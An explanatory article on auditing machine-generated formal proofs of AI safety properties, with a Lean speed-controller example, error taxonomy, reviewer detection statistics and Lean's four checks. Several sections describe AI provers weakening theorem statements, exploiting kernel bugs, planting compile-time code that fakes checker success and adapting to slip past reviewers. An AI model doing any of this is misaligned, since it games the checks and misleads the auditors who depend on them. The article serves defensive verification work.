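# Auditing machine-generated formal proofs of AI safety properties for hidden errors

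## What a formal proof of a safety property is, and where an error can hide

A formal proof is a proof written in a fixed logical language, precise enough that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians use formal proofs to settle arguments that are too long or complex for human referees to check fully, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification, a formal description of what a system must do or must never do. A safety property is a claim that, under stated conditions, a system never enters a defined class of bad states or never produces a defined class of bad outputs. Someone auditing a formal proof of a safety property looks for hidden errors, which are errors that have survived every check so far, so that a program accepts the proof even though the intended claim is unproved or false.

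For decades formal proofs were rare because they took so much work to write. The seL4 operating system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that the code meets its specification run to about 165,000 lines, as Donaldson (2026) recalls in a career retrospective. AI systems can now write proofs much faster. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an account by one of the developers of a verified compiler, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof in about four days; a comparable proof had taken the developer several months. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, mention a single AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines, which a sphere-packing project merged in February 2026. The person who receives such a proof did not write it and probably won't read it, so their main concern is how much work it takes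 to find any error it contains.

### How a formal proof works

People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. The author first writes definitions and then a theorem statement, meaning the formal sentence to prove together with every definition it depends on. Proofs rest on axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes propositions equal if they imply each other. The second makes things linked by an equivalence relation equal in the quotient, which is how one builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The third lets one pick an element from any non-empty type. All three are ordinary mathematics. An author can also add new axioms, and the theorem is then only as trustworthy as those axioms.

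The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof is valid. Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count, and it checks a single expression called a proof term. The claim "if p and q, then q and p" gives a simple example. A proof of "p and q" is a pair whose left half proves p and whose right half proves q. The proof term for the claim is a function that takes such a pair and returns it with the halves swapped. The kernel works out what each piece proves, finds that the new pair proves "q and p", and compares this with the claim. If the function returned the halves in their original order, the comparison would fail and the kernel would reject the term. The kernel checks a million-line proof by the same procedure, repeated many more times.

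People rarely write large proof terms directly. They write scripts of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "do induction on n", and each tactic is a small program that searches for a piece of the term. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, distinguished the script, a set of instructions for finding a derivation, from the derivation itself. Lean's developers call the translation from script to derivation elaboration. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, its output is in a core language much simpler than the one people write in, which is why the kernel can be so small. The Rocq Prover's documentation describes the same division of labour.

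The expanded proof is far longer than the source. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) examined Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. The main part of the project has about 450,000 lines of source, and running them in the proof assistant HOL Light takes about 1.3 billion elementary inference steps, far more than anyone is going to read. Excluding the 183 million steps that belong to general libraries, that is roughly 2,500 steps for each line the project's members wrote.

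The expanded proof doesn't have to match what the author had in mind, because any term that the kernel accepts for the statement will do. A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive points out that only the statement and its definitions have to be expanded correctly, and that a reader who wants complete certainty about them has to look at the expanded form.

### Which claims about AI systems have a formal version

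At least three kinds of AI safety property fit this mould.

- A neural network's output stays within given bounds for every input in a given region, for instance every image that differs from a reference image by less than some small amount. A network with fixed weights is a function built out of arithmetic, so this is an ordinary mathematical claim.
- A system under the control of a network never leaves a safe set of states, provided it starts inside.
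- The software that confines an AI, such as a sandbox or an access-control program, meets its specification. The claim concerns conventional code and leaves the AI's own behaviour open.

Freer and Subramanian work through a toy version of an access-control proof. A program goes through a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny", and the theorem is that a single "deny" anywhere in the list makes the final answer "deny". The proof is an induction on the part of the list that precedes the "deny". If an AI agent's requests to run commands had to pass such a program, the theorem would rule out one way for a forbidden request to get through. Donaldson and his collaborators have a more ambitious target in their Keystone project, the software that serves language models to customers. A failure there to isolate two customers who share a graphics processor could be serious. Donaldson finds the target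 attractive partly because it has an unusually clean specification. A transformer computes the next token as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding tokens, and the task is to prove that the heavily optimised serving code computes the same function.

None of this adds up to a proof that an AI system is safe in the everyday sense. No accepted formal definition exists for "does no harm", or for "is honest" or "acts in the user's interest", and without a definition there is no theorem statement to prove. Anyone who offers a formal proof of such a conclusion has put something narrower in its place. (The guaranteed safe AI proposal, which calls for proofs relative to a mathematical model of the world, would need formal definitions of at least some kinds of harm.)

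### A speed controller

Consider a vehicle whose speed $v$, in metres per second, changes once per time step $\Delta t$. A learned controller looks at the current speed and picks an acceleration $a(v)$, so the next speed is

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + a(v_n)\,\Delta t.$$

The safety property is that if the vehicle starts at or below 20, it never exceeds 20. Everything hangs on one lemma about the controller:

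$$a(v)\,\Delta t \le 20 - v \quad \text{for all } v \le 20.$$

In words, the controller never adds more speed in one step than the vehicle has left before the limit. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a limit of 20 m/s, it may accelerate by at most 10 m/s² at 19 m/s, and not at all at 20 m/s.

The theorem follows by induction. The starting speed is at most 20 by assumption. Suppose the speed is at most 20 after $n$ steps. Then the lemma applies to $v_n$, and the next speed is at most $v_n + (20 - v_n) = 20$. So the limit holds at every step. In Lean this looks as follows:

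```
theorem speed_limit (a : ℝ → ℝ) (dt : ℝ) (v : ℕ → ℝ)
    (step  : ∀ n, v (n+1) = v n + a (v n) * dt)
    (brake : ∀ x, x ≤ 20 → a x * dt ≤ 20 - x)
    (start : v 0 ≤ 20) :
    ∀ n, v n ≤ 20 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ k ih =>
    have h := brake (v k) ih
    rw [step k]
    linarith
```

The first five lines, up to `:= by`, are the statement, and the rest is the proof script. The last word, `linarith`, is a tactic that searches for a derivation of a linear inequality. The kernel checks that derivation, though it doesn't appear in the script.

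This version assumes the lemma as a hypothesis, `brake`, so the theorem applies to any controller that satisfies it. To apply the theorem to a particular controller, someone has to prove `brake` for that controller's network. That proof would make up nearly all of the total length, and the induction would still take seven lines. The lemma covers infinitely many speeds, so it can't be proved by checking them one at a time. A proof typically has to divide the range of speeds into pieces and bound the network's output on each.

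The induction would fail if the lemma were proved only for speeds between 0 and 20, a natural restriction since the vehicle doesn't reverse. Nothing in the statement prevents the speed from dropping below 0, where the narrower lemma doesn't apply. The author would need another lemma to show that the speed never drops below 0.

### Five places for an error

Suppose someone presents a finished proof that the speed controller is safe, but the controller is unsafe. The error can be in any of five places.

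1. A step is invalid. Say the proof of the lemma treats speeds up to 10 in one case and speeds from 11 to 20 in another, and then concludes that the lemma holds for all speeds up to 20. It doesn't follow, because the network might accelerate wildly at 10.5. A working kernel rejects this step.

2. An assumption has no proof. Lean lets an author write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor's marks for a proved theorem appear even if some lemma further down depends on that placeholder. An extra axiom does the same job less visibly, and if it contradicts the other axioms, then every statement becomes provable, including the speed limit.

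3. The checker has a fault. A checker is any program that accepts or rejects a finished formal proof, the kernel included, and a soundness bug is a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. These occur in practice. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) announces the repair of a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could have used it to get any theorem accepted, although the release notes add that such a program already had blunter methods.

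4. The statement means something else. This is a misformalisation. Suppose the author defines a speed as an element of Lean's type `Fin 21`, which contains exactly the whole numbers from 0 to 20. The theorem "the speed never exceeds 20" is then true of every controller whatsoever, since the type contains no larger number, and the kernel will quite correctly accept a one-line proof. Or the 20 in the theorem is in metres per second and the 20 on the road sign is in kilometres per hour.

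5. The formal model differs from the real system. The equation for $v_{n+1}$ has no hills in it. At a speed of exactly 20 the controller may choose zero acceleration, in line with the lemma, while a slope adds 0.5 m/s²; one step later the vehicle is doing 20.05. It gets worse from there, because the lemma puts no limit on the controller's behaviour above 20. Pollack thought this kind of gap impossible to close entirely, since a specification refers to a model of the physical world and no model is complete.

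Only some of these problems become more likely as proofs get longer. Each additional line could contain an invalid step or an unproved assumption, and it gives a human reader more to check. The checker stays the same size, but a longer proof exercises more of it, so the chance of running into a fault rises somewhat. The meaning of the statement and the accuracy of the model don't depend on the proof's length. The statement of the speed theorem takes five lines whether the proof of the lemma takes ten lines or ten million.

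Pollack concluded in 1997 that if a trustworthy checker has accepted a proof, a reader needs to check only the statement, the definitions it uses (and the definitions those use, and so on down) and any outstanding assumptions. But big theorems tend to have big statements. Donaldson cites an empirical study of seL4 and other large verification projects that suggests proof size grows with the square of statement size. If so, a proof a hundred times longer would come with a statement about ten times longer, which is still much less to read than the proof but can be long.

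### Honest authors and misleading ones

How closely an auditor must check a proof depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is a valid proof, even if the author makes mistakes and the author's tools have bugs. It calls code malicious if it is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. It recommends a different level of checking for each case.

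The distinction determines whether an auditor can rely on arguments from probability. Suppose a kernel has a flaw that only a bizarre combination of definitions can trigger. An honest author is very unlikely to stumble on that combination, so an auditor can reasonably stop there. That argument fails if the author is searching for flaws. Adams therefore advised auditors to assume malicious intent from the start. He had human motives in mind, because Flyspeck paid cash bounties for individual lemmas and accepted any script that added no axioms and produced the agreed result. To illustrate the danger, he showed a Flyspeck lemma, altered to make it false, next to a short script that HOL Light accepts as a proof of it. He disclosed the alteration only some pages later, where he invited expert readers to find the trick.

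An AI trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each accepted proof, is in much the same position as a contributor paid by bounty. Training strengthens whatever gets proofs accepted, and a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. Freer and Subramanian describe the threat from language models as subtly different from that of an adversary, because a model may not be trying to mislead anyone. But it will find workarounds that make the code compile, including unsound ones, so the same checks apply. Jason Rute, in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), was more worried about long proofs from systems trained this way than about other long proofs, because they might contain subtle hacks.

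Some of the workarounds don't tamper with the kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* praises AI provers but lists among their faults that they can silently weaken a theorem statement to make it easier to prove. In the speed example, a model stuck on `brake` could add a hypothesis that the controller never accelerates. Every step of the resulting proof would be valid, but the theorem would not cover a controller that does accelerate.

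Although most AI-written proofs that pass a kernel are probably fine, treating them all as potentially malicious takes fairly little effort, because the label only determines which checks to run and programs do most of the checking. The Lean Language Reference reserves its strictest procedure for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. When a proof determines whether an AI system may go into service, its author has at least as much to gain as in those cases from getting it accepted, whether or not it is correct.

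## How the effort of finding an error by reading grows with length

An auditor who wants to find an invalid step without relying on a checker has to read the proof. The time for one complete reading is the number of lines divided by the reading speed, and studies of code review give some idea of that speed. In a blog post about one such study, Conley reports that reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87% of cases.

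Suppose a careful reader manages 200 lines an hour and works 2,080 hours a year. Reading the 165,000 lines of the seL4 proofs would take about five months, and reading the 450,000 lines of the main part of Flyspeck would take a little over a year. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November is roughly 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Reading it would take about 85,000 hours, or 41 years.

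These are probably underestimates, because the reading speed comes from ordinary program code. To check a one-word line such as `linarith`, a reader must work out the derivation that the tactic found. Reading the expanded proof instead would take even longer. At one second per step, Flyspeck's 1.3 billion inference steps would take 174 working years.

The effort of finding an error by reading grows in proportion to length only if late lines take no longer to check than early ones. In ordinary mathematical prose they often take longer, because a late step can depend on something hundreds of pages back. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue that a reader has to hold the whole of an unstructured proof in memory, but can check a proof made of self-contained lemmas one lemma at a time. Formal proofs already have this structure,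 since every lemma lists its hypotheses.

Staying attentive is a separate problem. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines. This doesn't prove that the reviewers got tired, because large changes may contain fewer defects per line. Still, someone reading a proof for 30 years is unlikely to be as alert at the end as in the first week.

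### Reading only part of the proof

Suppose exactly one of a proof's $n$ steps is invalid. A reviewer picks $m$ steps at random and recognises an invalid step on sight with probability $d$. The invalid step is in the sample with probability $m/n$, so the chance of finding it is

$$P(\text{found}) = d \cdot \frac{m}{n}.$$

If each line counts as a step, a reviewer who reads 416,000 lines in a year covers 2.4% of the 17 million. If $d$ is 0.6, roughly what AI reviewers achieve on research papers in the tests described below, the chance of finding a single error is 1.5%. With ten invalid steps scattered through the proof, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 14%. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single error, though it is a decent way to detect an author who makes many.

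Reading every line raises $m/n$ to 1, but the chance of finding the error is still only $d$. More readings add nothing if every reader overlooks the same kind of step, but they help if each reader's oversights are independent of the others'. Five independent, complete readings at $d = 0.6$ find the error with probability $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%, and take about 200 person-years.

An experienced reader wouldn't choose at random, and would go straight to the lemmas that look suspicious. This works well against honest mistakes. Against an author who is hiding an error it can be worse than random choice, because the error will be in some dull lemma about rounding. Random choice guarantees the factor $m/n$ wherever the author puts the error, although a good disguise can still lower $d$. (There are special encodings in which a few random samples reveal any error with high probability, but an ordinary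 proof isn't written that way.)

### Many submissions to one reviewer

Machine generation makes proofs longer, and it also lets an author try many times. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs. A mathematician who submits three bad proofs in a career gets one through with probability 3%. A generator that submits 200 gets at least one through with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

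To keep this probability below 5%, the reviewer would have to wrongly accept no more than about one bad proof in 3,900.

The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If all 200 submissions are small variants of the same bad proof, and the reviewer either sees the flaw in all of them or misses it in all of them, the probability that at least one passes is back to 1%. It can also be much higher than 87%, because a generator that learns from each rejection will move towards whatever the reviewer overlooks, and after enough attempts it will probably find a flaw the reviewer misses. As long as each submission has a 1% chance of passing, the expected number of wrongly accepted proofs is two, whether or not the mistakes are independent. This doesn't hold for a generator that learns, because its later submissions have a better chance of passing than its earlier ones.

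An auditor who receives a proof of a safety property should ask how many earlier attempts the reviewer rejected, because a proof accepted after 199 rejections is much weaker evidence than one accepted at the first attempt.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

The best-documented case of a proof too long to referee is the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in August 1998. It consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and more than 3 gigabytes of computer code and data, according to Plus Magazine. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who began work in 1999. The review continued until they "became exhausted and quit", according to Hales (2024) in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

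The referees reviewed the proof of the Kepler conjecture mainly through a three-year seminar at Eötvös University, according to the journal editors' foreword, quoted in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009). The editors wrote that the referees checked specific assertions in detail and found them "essentially correct in every case tested", but couldn't check everything because much of the proof was a large number of inequalities with little internal structure. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct. In a letter reproduced in a National Academies book, Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have let them finish. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

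While preparing a more detailed text for formalisation, Hales and his collaborators found a gap in the original proof. It had not fully justified the assumption that certain regions can be taken to be simple polygons. The repair takes up about 13 pages. The gap is consistent with the referees' finding that every assertion they tested was correct. If a reviewer tests a tenth of the assertions and never makes a mistake, they will still miss a single bad one nine times out of ten.

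Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 to avoid relying on referees, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) say in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the project corrected hundreds of small errors and that the gap was the most significant one. They also found a bug in the original Java program that lists possible counterexamples. By luck, the original calculation never executed the faulty code, but the bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two cases. Paulson (2015) wrote in *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler* that formalising almost any mathematics exposes small gaps, most of them obvious steps and a few overlooked degenerate cases.

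Flyspeck verified a reworked version of the 1998 proof that divides space differently and uses a new collection of inequalities, so the team doesn't claim that the original was free of errors. The classification of possible counterexamples is a theorem in Isabelle, the rest of the proof is in HOL Light, and someone translated the statement of the classification from one system to the other by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. People still have to check it by reading, but comparing two versions of one statement is a much shorter task than refereeing the proof.

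To prove the inequalities, Flyspeck split their domains into more than 23,000 pieces and bounded the functions on each piece. The proof about the speed controller's network, with its ranges of speeds, would give a human reader a similar long list of cases with little structure. But most mathematicians already believed the Kepler conjecture, so a gap in its proof was likely to be repairable. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing in advance that a particular network is safe.

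### Ten results from OpenAI

A more recent test of human reading involved ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. An internal model produced the proofs, people wrote the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no surviving confirmed error in any principal result.

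Some of the 18 assessments work through constants and lemmas, while others look mainly at the structure of the argument or at its match with the Lean statement. They therefore do not amount to 18 complete readings by independent reviewers. Three of the ten chapters have only one assessment each. The two authors also organised the review project and contributed to it, and they say they are not independent of the record they assess.

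One apparent error was the reviewer's. Chapter 6, on quantum parallel repetition, contains a condition on the probability of $\overline{W_i}$, where the bar means that $W_i$ does not happen. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition on failure as a condition on success and objected that the lemma had the wrong sign. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after someone looked at the typeset page.

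Chapter 8 has not been fully verified. According to two assessments, nobody has confirmed an error, but one recommends minor revisions and the other major ones, because several analytic passages are too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this problem from a confirmed error and from a missing calculation that a reader can easily supply. The distinction is useful in any audit, because "no error found" can mean that a reviewer checked every step or that the reviewer couldn't follow the hard ones.

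It is unclear how reassuring the clean record is, because nobody planted errors in the manuscripts to measure what fraction these reviewers would catch. If a reader would have given a result a 5% chance of being wrong, and the review catches 60% of errors, a clean review lowers that chance to about 2%. Some of the better evidence for the ten results came from people who weren't checking the proofs. A later paper, for example, proves a stronger theorem than the one in Chapter 7, and the original conclusion follows if the definitions match. A proof that one company's controller is safe is unlikely to get this kind of confirmation.

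### How often reviewers find errors

Measuring $d$ directly requires giving reviewers proofs whose errors are already known. Most recent tests of this kind use AI reviewers. No one seems to have planted errors in a long formal proof and timed people looking for them, so the value of $d$ for human readers is still a guess.

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. These mistakes got past the authors, so they are a better model of hidden errors than planted ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reviewed each paper eight times, and every location flagged in any run counted. It still missed about 40% of the errors, and it raised several objections per paper that matched none of the disclosed errors. Some of those objections may point to real errors that the authors never noticed, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower. The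 same model found about 90% of the wrong steps in 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Those solutions are shorter and easier than the papers, so length alone can't be assumed to explain the difference.

These tests compared two versions of the reviewer. One read the original text, and the other first rewrote the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises and conclusion, and then checked each module separately. In one competition solution, an early result is that a set $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$, but a later lemma uses it as if all nonzero members of $S$ had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition but not the second. The reviewer caught this error once the rewriting had put the two claims side by side. As the proofs got longer, the modules stayed about the same size, so a long proof needed more checks but not harder ones.

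The third test used 16 AI-written attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. The reviewer was the stronger GPT-5.5, and it had to give the right reason for each objection. It found 54% of the errors when it read the original text once and 66% when the proof was divided into modules. In both cases, about a quarter of its objections were false alarms.

Other tests give similar figures. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asked models to judge AI-written proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for the right reason, and it also rejected 21.1% of the valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted 94% of the valid proofs and 51% of the invalid ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in published AI papers, and an AI checker found 60% of them.

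| Test | Material | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkallah and colleagues | 200 competition solutions | about 90% of wrong steps | fewer per solution with modules |
| Barkallah and colleagues | 100 full research papers | about 60% | several unmatched objections per paper |
| Barkallah and colleagues | 16 research-level proofs | 54%, or 66% with modules | about a quarter of objections |
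| *AdvancedMathBench* | AI-written advanced proofs | 73.3% of invalid proofs, 55.1% with the right reason | 21.1% of valid proofs |
| *To Err Is Human* | published AI papers, not proofs | 60% | 16.8% of objections, in a separate sample |

The share of errors found depends heavily on the reviewer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers. The best system found about 71% of them, while two open-weights models tuned for reviewing found at most 2.3%.

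GPT-5.5's error rate of 27% on invalid proofs is far too high for a reviewer who faces many submissions. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 96% chance of accepting at least one of ten invalid proofs. If only one submission in ten is valid, about three quarters of the proofs it accepts will be invalid.

### What AI reviewers change

AI reviewers remove most of the human hours from a first reading, since many copies can work on different parts of a proof at once, but a person still has to check their objections. If a proof of 17 million lines is divided into 85,000 blocks of 200 lines, a reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of sound blocks raises about 850 false alarms. At an hour each, a person would need about five months to settle them, compared with 41 years to read the whole proof. However, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to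 find errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The rate for short blocks might be quite different, but at 37.3% the false alarms alone would take 15 years.

Running the same reviewer again is easy but helps less than one might hope. In the test on research-level proofs, the model mostly missed the same errors each time. A single reading of the original text found 54% of the errors, and further readings barely raised that rate, whereas two independent readings would be expected to find 79%. With modules, repeated runs raised the rate from 66% to only 71%.

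This is a problem if the generator and the reviewer are the same model or closely related ones. A well-designed generator checks its drafts and discards those in which it finds a mistake. The remaining errors are the ones it missed, and a reviewer with the same weaknesses will miss them too. Its 60% detection rate on ordinary errors is very little evidence of how well it would detect these. Training the generator to get past a particular reviewer would make the problem worse.

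A model may miss an error in one context and catch it in another, though. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often write proofs containing invalid steps that they reject when shown those steps in isolation. This fits the gains from dividing proofs into modules, and suggests that an AI reviewer should see one lemma at a time without the surrounding argument. A reviewer model from a different developer may also help, but none of these tests measures how much different models' mistakes overlap.

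Where a program that applies fixed rules is available, it avoids this problem. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave the same evidence about research claims to such a program and to two AI judges. The program found all 553 planted faults, while the judges found 61.8% and 57.7%. The experiment was small, covering two papers and one helper program, and explicit rules could detect the faults it planted. Such rules can also detect an invalid step in a formal proof, so an auditor can leave that task to a proof checker.

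## What a proof checker establishes, and what checking costs

A proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows the rules. It doesn't need to understand the proof or judge whether it is plausible. The author has already made every difficult choice, so checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one.

The last step of the speed controller's proof is a small example. The tactic `linarith` has to show that the next speed can't exceed 20. It supposes the opposite, $20 < v + a(v)\,\Delta t$, and tries to combine this with the known facts into a contradiction. To do so it needs a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, such that the weighted sum reduces to $0 < 0$. Here the multipliers are 1 for the supposition, 1 for the braking inequality $a(v)\,\Delta t \le 20 - v$, and 0 for everything else. The sum is

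$$20 + a(v)\,\Delta t < v + a(v)\,\Delta t + 20 - v,$$

and its two sides are equal. Finding the multipliers takes a search, which gets harder with every extra inequality. The kernel receives them as part of the proof term and only has to do the addition.

The gap between the work of finding a proof and the work of checking it grows with the length of the proof. If a proof has 20 steps and ten moves are possible at each, a blind search may have to try $10^{20}$ sequences, while the checker goes through 20 steps. No competent prover searches blindly, but finding a proof still takes much longer than checking it. Alpöge began serious work on the Riemann Hypothesis on 6 October and had a proof of a more general result on 16 November, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The fastest checker later checked the finished proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

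If a checker has no soundness bug and accepts a proof, the theorem statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, but acceptance establishes nothing more. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or which tactics they used, which is why Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells audiences that they needn't trust him or his automation, only the small kernel. Rejection establishes even less, because a controller can be safe even if a proof of its safety has a gap.

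### When checking is slow

Compiling a Lean project takes much longer than checking the finished proof terms, because compilation runs the proof scripts and every tactic repeats its search. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) reports that compiling the Riemann Hypothesis proof took hours. One independent program checked the finished terms in 28 minutes.

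Even without any search, a short proof can require a huge computation. Suppose the speed controller reads its speed as a 16-bit whole number. There are only 65,536 possible speeds, so an author could prove the braking lemma with the single line `by decide +kernel`, which tells the kernel to evaluate the controller at each of them. If the controller instead had two 32-bit inputs, the proof would still be one line long, but the kernel would have to try about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. At a million combinations a second, that would take about 585,000 years. (An author can hand such a computation to compiled code, which is much faster, but then the theorem also depends on the compiler.)

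Flyspeck shows the same effect at a practical scale. Adams reports that the main text and the linear inequalities take about 5 hours to run, while the roughly 23,000 non-linear inequalities take about 5,000 hours, spread over some 600 parallel sessions. The non-linear inequalities average about 13 minutes each.

A proof that is slow to check is inconvenient for an auditor but not dangerous, because the auditor can set a time limit and treat any proof that exceeds it as unchecked. At worst, the auditor has to return a valid proof to its author, who can rewrite it so that more of the work is done before checking.

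### The four checks in Lean's manual

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

The first is the blue double check mark that the editor shows beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The manual describes this as enough for everyday work among people who trust one another. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance.

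The second is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. A `sorry` forgotten in a lemma the theorem depends on appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

But this list relies on Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted. A Lean project can contain programs that run while it compiles, and such a program can use low-level functions to add a theorem to the record without the kernel checking it. The third check, a tool called lean4checker, catches this by reading the stored proofs from disk and checking them with the kernel again. By then, however, the auditor has already compiled the project, and code that runs during compilation can do almost anything on the auditor's machine, including replacing lean4checker with a program that always reports success.

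The fourth check, which the manual calls the gold standard, uses a program called comparator. The non-profit behind Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), built it for competitions in which language models submit Lean proofs. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure. The auditor writes a short file containing the theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The submission must contain the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then takes these steps:

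1. It builds both files inside a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change.
2. It exports the results as plain data. The later steps read only this data, so code in the submission no longer gets a chance to run.
3. It compares the two versions of the statement, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It checks the proof's axioms against a list that the auditor has approved.
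5. It runs the submission through Lean's kernel and, if the auditor wishes, through nanoda, an independent checker written in the language Rust.

The comparison in step 3 is needed because Lean lets authors change what its notation means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In the speed example, an author could redefine `≤` as a relation that always holds. The theorem `speed_limit` would look the same, but comparator would detect that the two files define `≤` differently.

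Auditors can also leave a definition for the author to fill in, which is risky. In the documentation's example, a challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, in the hope that the answer will be "true" or "false". A submission can give the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence trivial. A safety proof could go wrong in the same way. If an auditor asks for a set of states that includes the starting state and that the controller never leaves, the set of all states qualifies. To rule this out, the auditor would have to add to the theorem that the set contains no state with a speed above 20. According to the documentation, every solution of this kind needs a further reviewer, possibly a human one.

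| Check | What it rules out, beyond the earlier checks | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark | An unfinished proof of the theorem itself; honest bugs in tactics | The statement's meaning; honest library authors; no bad axioms |
| `#print axioms` | Unfinished lemmas and extra axioms anywhere below the theorem | The statement's meaning; honest library authors |
| lean4checker | Theorems that bypassed the kernel; bugs in how Lean keeps its records | The stored files' format; code that hasn't tampered with the machine or the statement |
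| Comparator with an external checker | A changed statement; actively malicious proofs; a bug in only one checker | The auditor's own statement; Lean's logic; the sandbox; comparator itself; no bug common to all the checkers |

An AI-written safety proof needs the fourth check, because the manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and lists unaligned AI among the cases that call for comparator. The check adds little work if the auditor already has a statement they trust, since it requires the statement file, a short configuration file and a clean machine.

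### Adams's case for independent audits

Adams argued for such checks in 2016, when people still wrote the long formal proofs. By then, three major theorems had formal proofs: the four-colour theorem (50,000 lines), the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory (130,000) and the Kepler conjecture (500,000). As far as he could tell, hardly anyone outside the projects had examined them. Anyone could download and rerun the scripts, but he didn't think watching the output scroll past amounted to a check. He proposed that an independent expert audit each formalisation, disregard the team's reputation, and take account of known weaknesses in the proof assistant.

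His list of things to doubt includes the statement, the axioms and the proof assistant, since almost every proof assistant had accepted invalid inferences in some earlier version. He also worried that the project might not rebuild, that it might rebuild without producing the claimed theorem, and that the screen might show a formula that differs from the one in memory. The programs in Lean's sequence of checks now cover most of this list, but none can check whether the statement is the right one.

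Adams tried the idea in a partial audit of Flyspeck, and his account of the project's structure shows how much an auditor can learn without reading proof steps. The main session's final theorem states that the Kepler conjecture is true if the classification of possible counterexamples is complete and the non-linear inequalities hold. That session proves neither condition. About 600 other sessions prove the inequalities. A special routine checks that those sessions didn't rely on conflicting definitions or axioms, then adds the inequalities to the main session as one axiom. The classification is the one imported from Isabelle. Adams still regards the conjecture as formally proved, given those outside results, but a sceptic has to trust the routine and the transfers between sessions as well as the kernels. A Lean proof with this structure would fail the second check, because the inequalities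 would appear in its list of axioms.

### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. Head Topics reports that it has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 modules. He wrote in an accompanying note, quoted in Mint (2026), that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Nobody, including Alpöge, had read and understood the proof well enough to vouch for it, so confidence in it had to come from the checks.

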